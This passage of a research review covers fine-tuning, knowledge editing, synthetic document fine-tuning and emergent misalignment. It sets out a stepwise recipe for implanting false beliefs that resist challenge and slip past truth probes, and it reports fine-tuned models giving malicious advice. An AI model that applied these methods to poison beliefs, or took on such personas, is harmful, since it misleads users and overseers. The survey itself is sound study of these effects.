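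Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when they answered without thinking first, and 11–12% when they did think. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. This suggests that thinking mostly helped the models find stored answers. It could also have helped them work out answers from related facts, which a model would be more likely to have stored if it had stored the fact itself.

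Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited. But of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall only 63.3% from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. The company's product facts would be among the most obscure. O'Neill and colleagues ran Qwen3 with its thinking mode off. With it on, the model might have recalled some of the facts they counted as forgotten.

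A hidden fact can still be hard to recover. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied networks trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on a version with some rules deleted. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the more steps the networks needed to recover the deleted rules when trained on the original grammar again. This delay began to grow while a simple classifier could still read the relevant information from the networks' internal states almost perfectly. At the lowest level of the grammar, recovering the rules took longer than learning them from scratch.

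Some information does seem to disappear. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found that in models that learn a series of tasks, a linear classifier could still recover much of what seemed lost, but some concepts became harder to recover over time. A fact can therefore be hidden at first and partly erased later, which fits the slow decline that Palit and colleagues saw after the initial collapse and recovery.

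### Thousands of edits

Keeping a model up to date requires editing far more than twenty facts. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built WikiBigEdit, a set of about 506,000 questions and answers on facts that were new or had changed in the Wikidata database between February and July 2024. In their detailed test on Llama 2 7B, ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which stores edits in separate copies of some weights, did not collapse, but its accuracy drifted back to its level before editing within 10,000 edits.

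Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning did better than these specialised methods. It worked well for roughly the first 100,000 facts and then declined. Blending the old and new adapter weights after each of eight rounds of training nearly eliminated the forgetting. The comparison with the specialised methods somewhat favours LoRA, because LoRA trained on tens of thousands of facts together in each round. A search system that put stored answers in the prompt beat every method that changed the weights, with 79% accuracy on reworded questions. It hardly helped with questions that required combining two facts.

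AlphaEdit keeps working through more edits than ROME or MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan extended the original tests from 3,000 edits to 10,000, using CounterFact, a dataset of false claims about real subjects. The table shows how often the edited models gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
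| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

A model that chose between the two answers at random would score 50%, so at 5,000 edits the new facts had probably stopped having any useful effect. Suresh and Hariharan can't say whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by the end, which looks like real damage to the model beyond the hiding of particular facts. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that the strongest directions in the edited weight matrices rotated far over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, as general abilities collapsed.

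AlphaEdit's guarantee fails partly because its matrix P is only approximate. The keys of a large sample of old facts leave few directions completely free, so in practice the method also uses directions along which those keys have only small components. *BetaEdit* (2026) found that the resulting changes to old knowledge kept growing over 2,000 edits, often beyond those from MEMIT. The choice of sample matters too. *Moir* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit was stable on two families of models, but that on Qwen3, scores in mathematics and programming fell to nearly zero when the sample came from Wikipedia text. With a different sample, the scores stayed close to normal.

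Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace much of the damage to making edits one at a time. MEMIT can handle 10,000 edits if it makes them all together, so they derived a sequential update that gives the same result as a single batch. For one matrix, it simplifies to

W_new = W + λ(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹,

where λ is the weight given to new facts. The matrix A adds up λkkᵀ for every edit so far, including the new one, plus a similar sum for the sample of old keys. The formula resembles ROME's, but A⁻¹ shrinks the change in directions that many earlier facts use. Liu and colleagues prove that the size of the edited weights then stays below a fixed limit. For methods that ignore earlier edits, the corresponding limit grows in proportion to the number of edits.

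With this update, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of the facts after 10,000 single edits, and its MMLU score fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5%. The collapse seen with earlier methods is therefore avoidable. But the model gave the new answer to only 49.0% of reworded prompts and kept its original answer to only 8.8% of unrelated ones. On a second dataset, these figures were 84.5% and 37.2%. So even a stable method can leave a model unable to use new facts flexibly, and can change its answers to unrelated questions.

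The usual tests of editing can miss severe damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with five combinations of method and model, using published settings for MEMIT and AlphaEdit. In three of them, including AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU scores fell to the level of random guessing, but every edit still counted as successful.

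With a gentle LoRA setting, the same Qwen model kept its MMLU score but became worse at identifying which documents were reliable, even on subjects outside the edits. In Anand's test, which supplied a correct, an outdated and a misleading document with each question, the model's accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. A company that trains product updates into a model and also puts its manuals in the prompt should check that the model can still tell the current manual from an old one.

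## Implanted false beliefs: how many documents it takes

O'Neill and colleagues gave their model at most a couple of dozen examples of each fact. Other researchers have trained a model on tens of thousands of documents that all present one false claim as true, a method they call synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). A false claim is a demanding test because the model has to learn it despite what it learned in pretraining.

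The method comes from AI safety research, where people want test models with a known false belief. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it also uses SDF as one step in aligning its Claude models, training them on documents that reflect the principles it wants them to follow.

### From one description to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, turned a document generator from earlier safety projects into a general method for changing what a model treats as true. For the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F), it works like this:

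1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
2. Summarise the description as a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, have a language model list kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for particular documents of each kind.
4. Have the language model write several documents for each idea, with the universe context in its prompt.
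5. Have it criticise and rewrite each document.
6. Train the target model on the documents with the ordinary next-token loss, as in pretraining.

The universe context settles questions that the bare claim leaves open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, a year on Earth might have a different length, and documents that gave different lengths would undermine each other. Wang and colleagues at first reported that the rewriting step made a drastic difference. They later found that a bug had left the universe context out of the prompt for the first drafts, and some of those drafts contradicted the claim. Once they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly.

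Belief here loosely means behaving consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts. In the main experiments, researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 40,000 documents for each of twelve false claims. The model came to behave as if all but the most implausible claims were true. Its belief scores were lowest when the researchers described both the true and false versions of a claim and asked which was more likely.

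Two of their side results are relevant to ordinary facts. They trained models on true news from after the models' training data ended, using either real articles or generated documents with the same number of tokens, and the generated documents worked about as well. They also gave some of the models with implanted false beliefs further training on mathematical reasoning, and the beliefs did not weaken. The facts O'Neill and colleagues taught their models faded much faster, but those models saw far fewer examples, and their later training was on other invented facts, which probably interfere more than mathematics does.

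Slocum and colleagues refined the recipe and tested it much more thoroughly. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and began every synthetic document with the same short tag, which they excluded from the loss. Without these changes, the models brought up the implanted subject far too often. For example, a model with false beliefs about a drug for the nerve disease ALS might mention the drug when asked for career advice in healthcare policy. With the tag, the model learns to associate the subject with the tag, so it brings up the subject less often when the tag is absent.

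In most of their experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with a rank-64 LoRA adapter on one claim at a time. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain about 20 million tokens, 2,000 times as many as the company's thirty pages. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

Slocum and colleagues used 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility.

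| Grade | Example of a false claim | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No contrary text in the training data |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Some news coverage |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
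| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

### How many documents a belief takes

Slocum and colleagues tested how many documents it takes to implant a false belief by training the model on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, the model usually gave the false answer to direct questions about the subtle claims and the events before the cut-off. Adding more documents continued to strengthen belief in the egregious claims and raise scores on the hardest test, which shows the model both the true and false versions.

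A model that trains on more documents also takes more training steps, so the apparent threshold in the amount of text could instead be a threshold in the number of steps. At eight documents per step, 2,000 documents take 250 steps and 10,000 take 1,250. Slocum and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number of steps fixed and repeating a smaller set of documents. For the more plausible claims, they could use substantially fewer different documents without weakening the belief. For one egregious claim, that human reviewers always skip code marked with an "ignore" comment, belief on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000, each repeated about twenty times.

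The number of documents needed to implant a plausible claim depends mostly on how much training the model needs, and repeating a few thousand documents or fewer can provide enough. It also depends on how far each training step moves the weights. Wang and colleagues trained their open models at a learning rate of 0.00001, and a higher rate might well have produced belief with fewer documents. O'Neill and colleagues needed only 24 steps to teach Qwen3 a fact well enough to reason with it, but they did not test whether the model would defend it.

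The number of trainable parameters matters less. With a rank-1 adapter, which has one sixty-fourth as many as the usual rank-64 adapter, one pass through the 40,000 documents implanted the claims much less well, but ten passes again produced strong belief. A very small change to the weights can therefore store a false belief and many of its consequences, although this takes more training. This is further evidence against the idea that a new fact is lost because there is no room for it.

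Training on 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 made the models much less likely to bring up the implanted subject where it didn't belong, but it also weakened the belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also found that using fewer documents weakened the network's internal bias towards the subject but lowered the score for belief in the claim.

The company's thirty pages contain about as much text as twenty of these documents. The company would have to repeat the pages 100 to 500 times to reach 1 to 5 million tokens, and repeating the same sentences is a poor way to teach a model to use facts flexibly. Generating 2,000 to 10,000 documents from the pages would cost between $1 and $20 at Slocum and colleagues' prices. A lowest safe temperature of −17 °C doesn't conflict with the model's existing knowledge, so the company's facts should be among the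 easier ones to implant.

### What the documents need to contain

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of different prompts used to generate the documents, while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. With the fewest prompts, the documents were all paraphrases of the universe context. More varied documents hardly changed how the models did on direct questions, but greatly improved their performance on tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly. Paraphrases were also much less effective than more varied text in the work on expanding small corpora. A company that tested its model only with direct questions could wrongly conclude that paraphrasing the manual had been enough.

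Document quality depended most on whether the documents agreed with the universe context and stated the claim directly. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause of the weaker belief is unclear.

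The models also learned from documents that were labelled as false. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. One version of the notice also listed the untrue parts. Both versions weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. When the researchers asked the model directly whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false, so it was able to reject them but did not do so during training.

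A different warning did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that stated a claim, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer acted on the claim. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a part without changing its ordinary answers. A company should therefore not rely on a label such as "superseded" to stop a model from learning the temperature limit in an old manual. Leaving the manual out of the training data would be safer.

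### Three tests of depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like what the model learned in pretraining. They measured it in three ways and compared SDF with system prompting and AlphaEdit. For the system prompt, they used the most effective of 20 that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. For AlphaEdit, they shortened the universe context to a single statement and edited in each of its clauses.

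**Indirect use.** The smart-oven code and the bakery budget tested whether a model applied the cake claim when the request didn't mention it. The claim affects the budget because a hotter oven wears out sooner and so costs more to maintain. The researchers also asked about safety rules for a commercial bakery. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted 450 °F or 350 °F better, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Both SDF and prompting did well except on egregious claims. A false belief could also affect answers on fairly distant topics. For example, models with a false law of gravity changed their estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. SDF models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

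AlphaEdit mostly failed because it links a short subject to a short object, and many of the clauses did not fit that form. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the missing context makes the key less precise, because the model's internal state at the end of the subject also reflects the words before it. Adding more rewordings of each clause did not consistently help.

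**Resistance to challenge.** Besides the critique and the debate with a second model, the researchers warned the models that someone had just trained them on something false and told them to answer from first principles. Prompted models often gave up the false claim, while SDF models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model by citing details from the universe context. SDF models were again most likely to give up the egregious claims.

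Longer reasoning didn't correct the implanted beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. Its belief in the claims hardly changed, and it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it mentioned that 350 °F is the common advice but still settled on 450 °F. The researchers note that current training may not teach models to question what they have learned, so this could change.

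A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues trained one on general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. With both SDF and prompting, the probe usually classified false statements like the "450 °F" one as true and the real facts as false, except for the most egregious claims.

Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single Llama 3.1 8B model and added to the test 20 facts that were not in its training documents. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 claims and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each claim. They call these probes adversarial because the probes learn from examples how the model represents implanted falsehoods. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed all the SDF claims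 about events after the cut-off and three of the five about earlier events.

A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to truth. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style. The style also affected the models' answers. When the researchers asked a model whether it had any surprising beliefs, it often named the implanted one. Including true claims taught in the same way should reduce this problem, but it can't eliminate it if documents about false claims express more surprise than documents about true ones.

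### Why some claims fail

Plausibility appears to be the main limit on SDF in all three tests. To measure it, Slocum and colleagues gave the model questions with one true and one false option before fine-tuning, and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the false one. Across the 24 claims, this log-probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in belief after fine-tuning on most tests (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a much weaker predictor.

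Some of that correlation comes from how likely the model found the claims before training. A model that already leans towards a false news event will score high afterwards even if the documents add little. The r² is therefore a better guide to how likely a model is to end up with the false answer than to how much it can learn. The failures on egregious claims are better evidence that prior knowledge resists change, because the model gave those claims very little credence at the start and 20 million tokens of training still failed to implant them.

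In the Outlandish experiments, by contrast, less probable keywords caused more priming. A fact that is improbable given what a model has already learned may therefore be both harder to implant and more likely to show up in unrelated answers. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on an egregious claim and also put the claim in its system prompt, belief often fell significantly, perhaps because the prompt drew attention to how odd the claim was.

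Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in six of the claims stayed level or rose with model size. Teaching a model about SDF made no difference to its belief in the claims, even when the researchers first trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that described the method.

### A few hundred documents per fact

The dataset for *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) had only 200 to 500 documents per false fact, but it covered about 10,000 facts. During training, each document followed a prompt that stated its fact between two tags, and the loss covered only the document. The researchers then put a new false fact between the tags and tested whether the model, Qwen3-8B, would act on it as its own knowledge. An answer failed if it mentioned the prompt as its source.

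The original model passed 9% of simple questions because it nearly always said where it had got the information. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the new model came close to models that had each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact, except when the questions concerned events after the cut-off. It was weaker when a question assumed the true version or when the user pushed back.

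These numbers don't measure how many documents a model needs to store a fact, because the test facts never appeared in training and the weights held no information about them. Training on a total of 2 to 5 million documents taught the model how to treat whatever text appeared between the tags. The model probably learned little about the training facts themselves, because each fact was already in the prompt, which leads to the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues described.

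The comparison also shows that a model can use a claim in indirect reasoning, without citing a source, when the claim is only in its prompt. A test of indirect use can therefore establish that a model has stored a claim only if the prompt doesn't contain it. Slocum and colleagues' tests of SDF models meet this condition.

### Spread to neighbouring beliefs

If a model learns that astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, it should also become more confident that schools have updated their science lessons. Experiments on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters tested this with truth probes, using three of Wang and colleagues' egregious claims and 20 statements of each type. In the smaller model, training on false baking instructions raised the probe's average probability from 0.27 to 0.80 for the implanted claim and from 0.48 to 0.75 for its consequences. In the larger model,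 the probability rose from 0.09 to 0.47 for the claim but hardly changed for its consequences.

The result depended on the claim. After training on documents asserting that the results of calculations vary with location, the larger model's beliefs about the consequences of that claim also shifted, by 0.16. The smaller model extended its new beliefs to their consequences more consistently, but it also changed its assessment of unrelated statements. Slocum and colleagues found much stronger indirect effects in a 70-billion-parameter model, though they judged its answers instead of reading its internal states, so the results aren't directly comparable.

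The effect of fine-tuning on a model's opinions may weaken in a similar way. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that the political shift was smaller on questions further from the training topics. The shift still affected the models' behaviour on a task that measures gender bias.

Implanting a false belief may also weaken a model's distinction between true and false statements in general. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training on the false claims shrank the gap between the probe's average probabilities for plainly true and plainly false statements from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on dialogue left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so the cause could be mostly the change in the kind of text rather than the falsehood of the claims.

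The study of facts in the prompt gives stronger evidence of harm, because it tested whether models could tell 24 real entities from 24 fictional ones, such as the Ondari River. Models trained by SDF on a single claim became worse at this, while the model trained on thousands of facts in prompts kept most of its ability. The second model's training data also included true facts and ordinary instructions, which may have protected it. A company that generates documents about a real product wouldn't be training the model on falsehoods, but it should still check that the model hasn't become too ready to accept invented product names.

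### Whether this counts as belief

Critics of SDF doubt that a model which repeats an implanted claim believes it. Some compare the model to a party member who has learned to recite propaganda but would see through it on reflection. Defenders reply that the chat assistant states the claim even though the training documents look like web pages and never show it doing so. They add that the assistant can't pick out the claim as false when warned.

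Researchers also dispute whether the tests measure belief. In one experiment, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' main tests when a system prompt told it to pretend that a false claim about honey was true. The model didn't need to believe the claim to do this. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend, and it did well on direct questions but poorly once they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. SDF models did much better when told to scrutinise theirs, which is decent evidence that they are doing something other than pretending.

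Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that SDF doesn't settle what a model believes, because the result still has to be checked with the same uncertain tests as any other belief. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict what the system does. On this view, the cube-law model is a borderline case, because attributing the belief predicts how it solves physics problems but not how it critiques a text.

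Smith and colleagues also stress that a model's apparent beliefs depend heavily on context. When they told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it hard to convince Gemini otherwise. But it dropped more far-fetched roles as soon as they said it could stop pretending. They conclude that a plausible prompt may change what a model believes, while an implausible one may only get it to play a role. The SDF results also differ between plausible and implausible claims.

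Wang and colleagues propose a stricter test, which is to train the model itself to tell its true beliefs from its implanted ones and see whether it can. The adversarial probes are a simple version of this test, and most claims implanted with SDF failed it.

The dispute matters less for the narrower question of whether the training data reached the weights than it does for someone who has to rely on the model's actions. Even an SDF model that was only playing a part would need to have learned the 450 °F figure in training, because its prompt doesn't contain it. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as agents, writing code or operating software, because their actions can contradict their statements, and a chat transcript offers no comparable check.

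## Small datasets that change general behaviour

Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant a false belief firmly. Changing a model's general behaviour can take far fewer examples, and the change is often accidental.

### A thousand examples

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which dates from 2023, holds that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, so a small set of good examples should be enough to teach it how to talk to users. *LIMA* tested this by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, or about 750,000 tokens. Most came from online forums and how-to pages, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

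Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 sample dialogues to its fine-tuning data greatly improved its longer conversations.

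This is good evidence that a few examples can teach a model a manner of responding. It is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning can't teach facts, because the researchers didn't try to teach the model new facts and count how many it learned. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that such studies show superficial methods work to some degree but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial. Other critics point out that models keep improving on many tasks with much more fine-tuning, which suggests they didn't already have all the knowledge and skills they needed.

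*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* tries to settle the dispute by replacing the hypothesis's vague terms with a length. It defines the complexity of a task T for a model with weights θ as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T, given access to θ.

The program can contain training examples, adapter weights or a prompt. The hypothesis is then that, with a pretrained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for short ones that worked on mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Before post-training, models typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores,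 and post-training reduced this by several orders of magnitude.

A short program can still contain many facts. At 50 bits per fact, 151 kilobytes could hold about 24,000. Adapting a model may therefore add knowledge even though it takes little information.

### Short answers to everything

Fine-tuning on facts can also cause unwanted changes in how a model behaves. *InstructReplay*, published in November 2026, fine-tuned three chat models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs about either energy and engineering or recent biomedical research. This table gives the effect on general benchmarks, averaged over the six combinations of model and subject.

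| Benchmark | Change in accuracy (points) | Median answer length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | −44.9 | 190 → 20 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 → 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | 46 → 23 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 → 42 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.4 | – |

The first four scores fell by 35 points on average. MMLU hardly changed, probably because the researchers scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so the models didn't have to write anything. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. Asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, one fine-tuned model wrote a single sentence. The models seem to have kept most of their knowledge but stopped using it in full answers.

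The remedy is a form of self-distillation:

1. Before fine-tuning, have the original model answer 9,600 general instructions, and save the answers.
2. In every training step, combine 32 examples of new facts with 32 saved answers.
3. Use the ordinary next-token loss on the new facts. On the saved answers, penalise any difference between the model's current predictions and those of the original model.

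The loss has nearly the same form as the one Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts, with a weight λ of 0.25 on the penalty. The average decline across all five benchmarks fell from 28.1 points to 2.4. Accuracy on reworded questions about the new facts rose by 15.5 points, compared with 15.2 after ordinary fine-tuning.

The choice of text for the penalty mattered most. When the researchers applied it to the answers about new facts, the model's IFEval score still fell by 43 points. The score fell by 14 points when they used text the model had generated outside the chat format, and by less than 3 when they used the model's own answers to instructions. Kaplan and colleagues applied their penalty to questions and answers about facts, so a company that copies their method should check separately that the model can still do other tasks, such as writing a letter.

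The gain of 15 points in new facts is small. The 300 training steps were a single pass through the data, and Kaplan and colleagues found that a model learns the answer format in the first pass or two and most of the unknown facts later. The result therefore doesn't show whether replay still works when training continues until the model has learned nearly all the facts. The saved answers covered the same kinds of task as the benchmarks, and the researchers didn't test whether replay protects other behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests.

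### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found a rate of about 20% on eight questions selected because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

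*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, the researchers generated 6,000 questions with three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on correct answers to the same questions, so the cause must be the content of the answers and not fine-tuning itself. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

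They also mixed correct and incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it took three quarters. A model misaligned by insecure code returned almost to normal after 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each step. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, although the model retrained this way remained more likely to write insecure code.

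Emergent misalignment is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated it in GPT-4o, then trained two versions of each of 12 open models on 5,400 examples of code, one version on insecure code and the other on secure code. They compared the two versions because any fine-tuning, even on secure code, can make a model somewhat less safe. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned in the insecure version than in the secure one in both training runs. Both models have more than 200 billion parameters. The effect may require such a large model only when the training data is code, since Wang and colleagues at OpenAI cite work in which training on bad advice made 40% of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned.

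In the cases where misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment became detectable. Stopping training early would therefore avoid most of the harm. Early stopping is less helpful to a company teaching facts, because it can also prevent a model from learning them.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the measurements more comparable by training eight open models on 13 datasets with one procedure. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways, so the overall rate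 alone does not show how a model misbehaves. But Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### The persona explanation

Fine-tuning a model on bad car advice can make it recommend robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They identified the features that became more active after training on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time.

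One feature, called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

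These results suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Some characters are more likely than others to give wrong answers, so training on wrong answers strengthens those characters, along with the rest of their behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports part of this account. It extracts a persona direction before any narrow fine-tuning, so the direction can't be a product of that training. But Domingues and colleagues describe the explanation as contested. Some researchers put more weight on the intent that the training data implies, and others on properties of the training process.

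### Old bird names

A dataset can shift a model's apparent persona even when every answer in it is harmless. In "Weird Generalization", a study from late 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete American bird names from an 1838 book. The model then began to answer unrelated questions as though it were living in the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in open models.

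Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding ordinary data can make this effect much stronger. They trained two open models on 600 requests from a user with a particular name, answered with outdated bird names. When that user asked general questions, at most 10% of the answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with bird names still in use, raised the share to 72% in Qwen3-8B and 77% in Gemma 3 4B. The models rarely answered anyone else this way.

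This is the opposite of what dilution by other training data usually does. Clarke and colleagues explain it with a simple regression model. If the training data contain only outdated names, the old-fashioned answers could be linked to either the user or the task of naming birds. The regression attributes them mostly to the task, so they have little effect on other questions. Adding modern names shows that the task alone doesn't call for old-fashioned answers, so the user's name becomes the cue. Mixing in ordinary data is therefore not always a safe way to remove side effects, especially if the added data closely resemble the data that cause them. Unrelated instruction data did weaken the effect.

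Small datasets that change a model's general behaviour may be common. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples that each shift one of eight behaviours, including a 19th-century persona. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets also measurably shifted the behaviour of all five other models they tried.

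People found it hard to tell from the datasets which behaviour would change. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers who read samples guessed correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. The chance level is high because most of the datasets change several behaviours. A leading language model guessed correctly 86% of the time.

In these numbers, Ye and colleagues counted any statistically clear rise above the original rate, and many of the rises were modest. Some datasets also failed to produce the same effect when the researchers trained on them again. The study shows that 150 examples can shift a tendency, but it doesn't show that the shift is usually large.

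### Predicting how far a persona spreads

The spread of a persona follows a fairly regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe or flattering advice. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings, then compared the rate of bad answers on the training subject with the rate on other subjects. The results for each pair of subjects lay close to one line:

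Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_training).

Here p is the share of answers that show the persona, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how strongly the persona spreads. Flattery spread almost completely, appearing about as often on new subjects as on the training subject, but unsafe advice spread less.

Weight decay and the rank of the LoRA adapter hardly changed the slope, so they reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model learned. Training only some of the layers did change the slope. For unsafe medical advice spreading to DIY questions, it was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If the rate on medical questions rose from 50% to 84% and the rate on DIY questions started at 16%, the DIY rate would rise to about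 36% with the first slope and 26% with the second.

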